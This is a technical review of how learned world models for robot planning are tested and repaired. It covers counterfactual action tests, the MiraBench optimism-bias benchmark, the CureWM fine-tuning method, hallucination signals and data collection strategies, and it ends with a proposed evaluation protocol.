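Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, trained a model to predict changes in state instead of whole states, and added a penalty when a second network couldn't recover the action from the predicted change. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, this raised the success rate from 73.3% to 90.7% on ordinary starts, and from 3.7% to 52.0% on harder starts with the gripper away from the cube. Model versions with lower error on recorded transitions did not always have higher success rates.

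### Same situation, different action

A better test is to reset a simulator to a recorded state, run an action sequence that differs from the recorded one, and compare the outcome with the model's prediction for the same state and actions. Repeating this with many sequences from one state shows whether the model's predictions distinguish between them.

For planning, the most important sequences are those that the planner would keep. Qiu and colleagues execute a whole set of candidates from the same state and calculate a regret for the k candidates with the best predicted scores:

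R = (lowest real cost among those k − lowest real cost in the set) / (range of real costs in the set).

If real costs range from 2 to 12 and the best of the model's top 30 candidates has a real cost of 4, the regret is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2. This measure tracked success more closely than how accurately the model ranked all the candidates. That makes sense for the cross-entropy method, because ranking errors among the candidates it discards don't affect the result.

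Keeping the situation fixed is harder outside a simulator. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat pushed by a hidden current. Steering differently on a second trip doesn't reveal what would have happened on the first, because the current may have changed. The paper proves that a world model trained on actual transitions can't determine this on its own, however much data it has.

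Its remedy adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. Suppose the boat steered straight and ended up 2 meters west of where the model predicted. If the model predicts that steering right would have taken it 3 meters farther east than steering straight, the estimate for steering right is 1 meter east of the original prediction. On four simulators, this method raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it still needs a model that correctly predicts how the outcomes of the two actions differ.

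A simulator can repeat the same disturbance by reusing its random numbers. On a real robot, testers have to repeat each action several times and compare how often it succeeds with how often the model predicts success.

### MiraBench and the bias towards success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a world model may learn to predict success whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that measures this *optimism bias*, the share of failing action sequences for which a model predicts success. It also tests whether predicted videos obey basic physics and follow ordinary commands.

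To produce failures, the researchers edit the actions of a successful demonstration in one of six ways:

- The hand grips with half the usual command.
- The hand lets go while carrying the object.
- The hand's movements run ahead of the arm's, so it opens too early.
- The arms shake while making contact.
- The wrists tilt by about 46 degrees.
- The arm moves 30% too far as it approaches the object.

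The bias score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that the model more often preserves the failure. These are 7 of the 12 model configurations tested:

| Model | Completes ordinary tasks (%) | Preserves failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, with further robot training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, with further robot training | 92.0 | 12.8 |
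| Happy Horse | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |

Further training on robot demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at ordinary tasks but worse at predicting failure. From the start, the larger model was worse at predicting failure. So a model can follow ordinary commands well and still be unreliable for comparing good plans with bad ones.

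A vision-language model produces the scores by comparing late frames of the ordinary and edited videos. It counts a prediction as optimistic if most pairs show the object in about the same place or condition. Its labels matched those of human annotators 87.8% of the time overall, but it found only a third of the Happy Horse videos that people had labeled optimistic, so Happy Horse's score of 56.4 is probably too high. A video can also avoid the optimistic label because it is too poor to show a recognizable success, and Yang and colleagues warn that this helped Wan 2.1 in their pilot study.

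Comparing DreamDojo with Happy Horse, Kling and Wan is also unfair. DreamDojo receives motor commands and has to predict from them that the object will fall. The other three models receive text prompts, some of which describe the failure itself, such as the robot letting go before reaching the destination.

The most serious weakness is that Yang and colleagues assume every edited sequence fails, without running the sequences to check. Xu and colleagues ran 1,680 sequences with the same six kinds of edit on simulated robot-arm tasks, and 1,196 (71%) still succeeded. Even at the highest severity, only 158 of 336 failed. The tasks and robot were different, so these figures don't give an error rate for MiraBench. But if an edited sequence would succeed, MiraBench counts a correct prediction of success as optimism.

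### Repairing a model with executed failures

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published CureWM, a repair method that includes this check. It changes the actions in a successful demonstration from some point on, with several degrees of severity. A simulator or a real robot runs each edited sequence, and the researchers add both the failures and the successes to the original data. They then fine-tune the model without changing its design or training objective.

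The main test used Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts future images and assigns a value, which is higher when the model predicts success. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups. CureWM's training sequences, 242 failures and 580 successes, all came from the Goal group. The 1,680 test sequences for that group, 484 verified failures and 1,196 successes, were edited from other demonstrations.

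A failure with a value above 0.5 counts as optimistic, and a success with a value of 0.5 or less counts as a false alarm. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a model with the same amount of extra training on the original data, and the figure after it is for CureWM.

| LIBERO group | Optimism (%) | False alarms (%) | Sum of the two | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6 → 30.2 | 31.0 → 38.0 | 110.6 → 68.2 | 0.495 → 0.743 |
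| Spatial | 64.0 → 47.7 | 36.3 → 35.0 | 100.3 → 82.7 | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.9 → 37.4 | 57.4 → 59.4 | 111.3 → 96.8 | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 99.1 → 99.4 | 101.6 → 101.9 | 0.483 → 0.493 |

If a model's values are unrelated to the real outcomes, failures and successes are equally likely to score above 0.5, so the rates of optimism and false alarms add up to 100%. For a useful model, the sum should be well below 100%, but no group's sum was that low before the repair.

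On LIBERO-10, the model's optimism is only 2.5% because it labels nearly everything a failure, including 99.4% of successes. The cutoff may be part of the reason. The model learned values discounted by 0.99 per step, so even a certain success 69 steps away has a value just under 0.5. But a different cutoff wouldn't help much, because the values barely separate successes from failures (AUC 0.493).

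On the Goal tasks, the repair improved the separation between successes and failures. The average value of failures fell from 0.602 to 0.300, while that of successes fell only from 0.605 to 0.582. Optimism remained higher in three other training runs, at between 37.6% and 43.0%. Most of the test demonstrations also appeared, unedited, in the original training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar demonstrations.

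The improvement also depended on the type of edit. The AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking arms. For tilted wrists, false alarms almost doubled, from 35.0% to 68.4%. When the researchers left one type of edit out of training, the repaired model improved partially on weak grips and early releases, but on one set of tilted-wrist failures, optimism rose from 57.6% to 69.7%. A test that uses only the kinds of failure in the training data will therefore overstate how well a repair works.

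Checking the outcomes of the edited sequences also mattered. When Xu and colleagues labeled every edited sequence a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, below the 16.9% with correct labels. But the model then gave successful training sequences an average value of only 0.147, and the gap between successes and failures on the test set was 0.103, compared with 0.282 with correct labels.

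The researchers tested CureWM on a real robot arm that picks up and places a cup. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Across two evaluations, predictions were optimistic for 27 of 30 failures after ordinary fine-tuning and for 10 of 30 after CureWM. Three people also judged the predicted videos for 15 failures in the first evaluation, without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, 8 of the videos from the model before repair showed a success, and none of CureWM's did. CureWM was trained on 145 trajectories and the ordinary model on 31, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data. Repairing the model with cup data did not help it predict failures in picking up cubes.

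Better predictions of failure also didn't make the robot more successful. The average success rate on LIBERO was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. On simulated kitchen tasks, 5,000 steps of training with grasping failures cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30. Cosmos Policy chooses actions as well as predicting their outcomes, and some of the drop seems to come from training it to reproduce failed actions. Leaving those actions out of the training loss raised the number of successful openings to 20.

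### Three kinds of hallucination

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for where a world model's predictions go wrong. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they distinguish three kinds.

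*Perceptual* hallucination occurs before the model predicts anything. The model compresses each image into a code, and when it reconstructs an unfamiliar maze from that code, it may draw the walls of a maze from the training data. In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. *Scene-diverging* hallucination happens during longer rollouts, for example when the ball in Pong teleports back into play after a point.

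Researchers can test whether a model ignores actions without running new trials. They shuffle the recorded actions among examples and measure how much the one-step prediction error rises. Hansen and Wang say the model ignores actions if the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the normal error. A higher ratio shows only that the model responds to actions, and its predictions could still be wrong for actions that are not in the data.

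They also propose three signals that a running model can calculate without knowing the real outcome:

- The *round-trip residual* turns a predicted code into an image and back into a code, and measures how much the code changes.
- *Flow instability* uses the fact that the model produces each frame by removing noise in several steps. It measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame still changes in the later steps.
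- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. For detecting tasks in which the model ignored actions, the signals had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. For detecting diverging scenes, their AUCs were 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as the 0.93 for motion alone.

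The signals are therefore more useful for detecting ignored actions than for detecting divergence. These sequences came from the training tasks and contained recorded actions, so the correlation may be weaker for actions that a planner selects. Like ensemble disagreement, the signals can also miss errors that the model makes consistently. For example, all three may be low when a model confidently predicts success for a failing grasp.

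### Filling the gaps

Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds of hallucination to low coverage. Their simplest remedy is to sample every task equally often during training, rather than every frame, because the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least supplied only 0.7%. When they trained the part of the model that predicts the next frame this way, with the amount of training unchanged, rollouts improved by 0.46 decibels (roughly 10% less squared error) and the action-shuffling ratio rose by 0.27.

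Resampling can't help with situations that are entirely missing from the data. For ten tasks absent from the training data, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. In the curiosity-driven version, the model simulates several action sequences, and the system carries out the one with the highest round-trip residual. The table shows how well a planner performed with the model after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions scored 0.118.

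| New data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data collection reached about 90% of the score achieved with expert or human data, without using either. Fine-tuning on random actions made the predicted images far more accurate, but the planner performed worse than it did with no fine-tuning. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

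This method involves trying the actions whose effects the model predicts worst, so it is suitable only where a mistake can't do lasting harm.

### Low coverage or missing contrasts

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters which failures a model learns from. They ran the robot's own policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 failures, and trained one model on 140 of them. They trained a second model on 140 failures from edited demonstrations, matched by task. Both models also learned from the same 580 successful edited sequences and trained for the same number of steps.

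| Training failures | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap | Optimism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added failures | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79.3 |
| The policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 66.9 |
| Failures from edited demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 46.9 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the model's values for failures and successes by similar amounts, so the model learned little about which actions fail. Training on the edited demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failures. One explanation is that each edited failure shares its opening actions with a success, so the model can't use the starting scene to predict which of the two will fail. The policy's own failures lacked this contrast, because only 69 of the 140 had a recorded success from the same starting state, and even those 69 differed from the matching success from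 the first action.

The comparison favors the edited demonstrations, however, because the researchers used the same six kinds of edit to make the test failures. A test on the policy's own failures might narrow the difference. Xu and colleagues also note that the two sets differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared opening may not be the only cause.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if coverage refers to combinations of states and actions. Sampling tasks equally or visiting more states doesn't add untried actions in familiar states. The model Hansen and Wang trained was less exposed to this gap because their data included expert actions that they had weakened, reversed or skipped at random. Neither study compares edited demonstrations with curiosity-driven collection on an equal budget.

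Before collecting data, it makes sense to find out whether the larger gap is in states or in actions. If the model can't reproduce an image of the current scene, it needs more varied states. On the ten new tasks, fine-tuning only the next-frame predictor on random actions left rollouts 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last image. Fine-tuning the image encoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better than repeating it. If the scenes look right but shuffling the actions hardly changes the error, trying different actions from the same starting points is likely to help more.

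### Learning from the planner's mistakes and from human judgment

New data can also come from running the planner's own plans. In December 2025, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* introduced *online world modeling*. The planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to move the model's predicted result closer to the goal. A simulator then runs the finished plan, and the real sequence of states goes into the training data. The new data therefore cover the actions that the planner chooses.

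The results were mixed. When the planner could replan along the way, success in a maze rose from 68% to 88%, but it stayed at 76% on PushT and at 80% on a navigation task called Wall. Without replanning, success in the maze fell from 24% to 14%.

*Adversarial world modeling*, from the same paper, did better and needs no simulator. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and trains the model to still predict the original outcome. With replanning, success rose to 92% on PushT and 94% on both other tasks. After training with either method, the model's error on PushT was no longer higher for the planner's trajectories than for expert ones.

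The adversarial method adds no evidence about untried actions. It assumes that a slightly different action has the same outcome, which makes the predictions smoother and the search easier. This assumption is reasonable for pushing a block, but it could hide the small difference that makes a grasp fail. Testing on edited actions is therefore especially important for a model trained this way.

*RENEW* (July 2026), by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, corrects a model using judgments of which of two imagined transitions is more realistic. Training raises the preferred transition's share of the total probability that the model gives to the two. For example, if the model gives 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at it, training raises the share for stopping from 0.3/0.9, or one third. To reduce the number of labels needed, *RENEW* collects judgments mostly for states where the members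 of an ensemble disagree.

With 1,600 labels, the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random states. In 20 × 20 mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. Learning a world model from scratch this way was far less efficient and took about a million labels to match 1,000 real transitions.

A program that knew the true rules supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes. People can easily see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but they can't tell from an imagined blood pressure reading whether an untried dose would have that effect, so their preferences there would only add another assumption. Choosing questions by disagreement also misses errors that the whole ensemble shares. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction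 error and disagreement, but not whether a planner exploited the repaired model less.

### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for deciding whether a planner may use a world model.

A test of untried actions should start from recorded successes and change the actions by several different amounts, so that some edited sequences fail and others still succeed. At least one type of edit should be absent from the model's training data. The test should also run sequences that the planner chooses from the same starting states, because the planner may find errors that hand-made edits miss, and some sequences drawn at random from the planner's candidates for comparison. None of these trials should be used to repair the model later, unless new ones are collected afterwards to test it.

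A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a model is optimistic about actions that fail. If it is optimistic about 6 of 15 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. If it is optimistic about none of 60 independent failures, the rate is probably below 5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would require about 300 independent failures, again with no optimistic predictions. At the failure rate that Xu and colleagues found, 60 starting states with four edits each would give 240 trials and about 70 failures. It helps to use many starting states because trials from the same state tend to have similar results. If outcomes vary by chance, each sequence also needs several runs.

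Testers should report several measures together, because a model can score well on a test for over-optimism by predicting that everything fails. The limits below are starting points, and testers should set their final values before seeing any results.

| Measure | Problem it detects | Result that should block planning |
|---|---|---|
| Error with shuffled actions divided by normal error | The model ignores actions | Below 1.1 |
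| Optimism, false alarms and AUC | Predictions unrelated to outcomes, or general pessimism | Optimism and false alarms add up to about 100% or more, or the margin of error of the AUC includes 0.5 |
| Optimism about failing plans that the planner chose | Model exploitation | The upper end of the margin of error exceeds the failure rate that users can accept |
| Regret among the planner's top candidates | The search keeps bad plans | No lower than for the same number of candidates drawn at random |
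| Real success with the planner in control | Better predictions that don't lead to better decisions | No higher than under the current policy |

If the model predicts success for even one action that causes permanent harm, the planner should lose access to that kind of action, however good the model's average results are.

A failed measurement also shouldn't count as a pass. Before judging video predictions, Xu and colleagues require the recorded success and failure to differ by more than the model's error on successful actions. In their second robot evaluation, three of four models failed this check. One of the three was a repaired model that appeared optimistic about only 17% of failures. They excluded those results and adapted all the models further before testing again.

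Some actions can't be tried just to check a world model. A hospital, for example, can't give patients large untried doses for this purpose, and a simulator of the human body may rest on the same assumptions as the model. Doctors sometimes treat similar patients differently, and comparing those patients gives a partial test, although the doctors may have had reasons that weren't recorded. A hospital planner should choose only among treatments supported by at least such a comparison, and leave any others to a supervised clinical trial.
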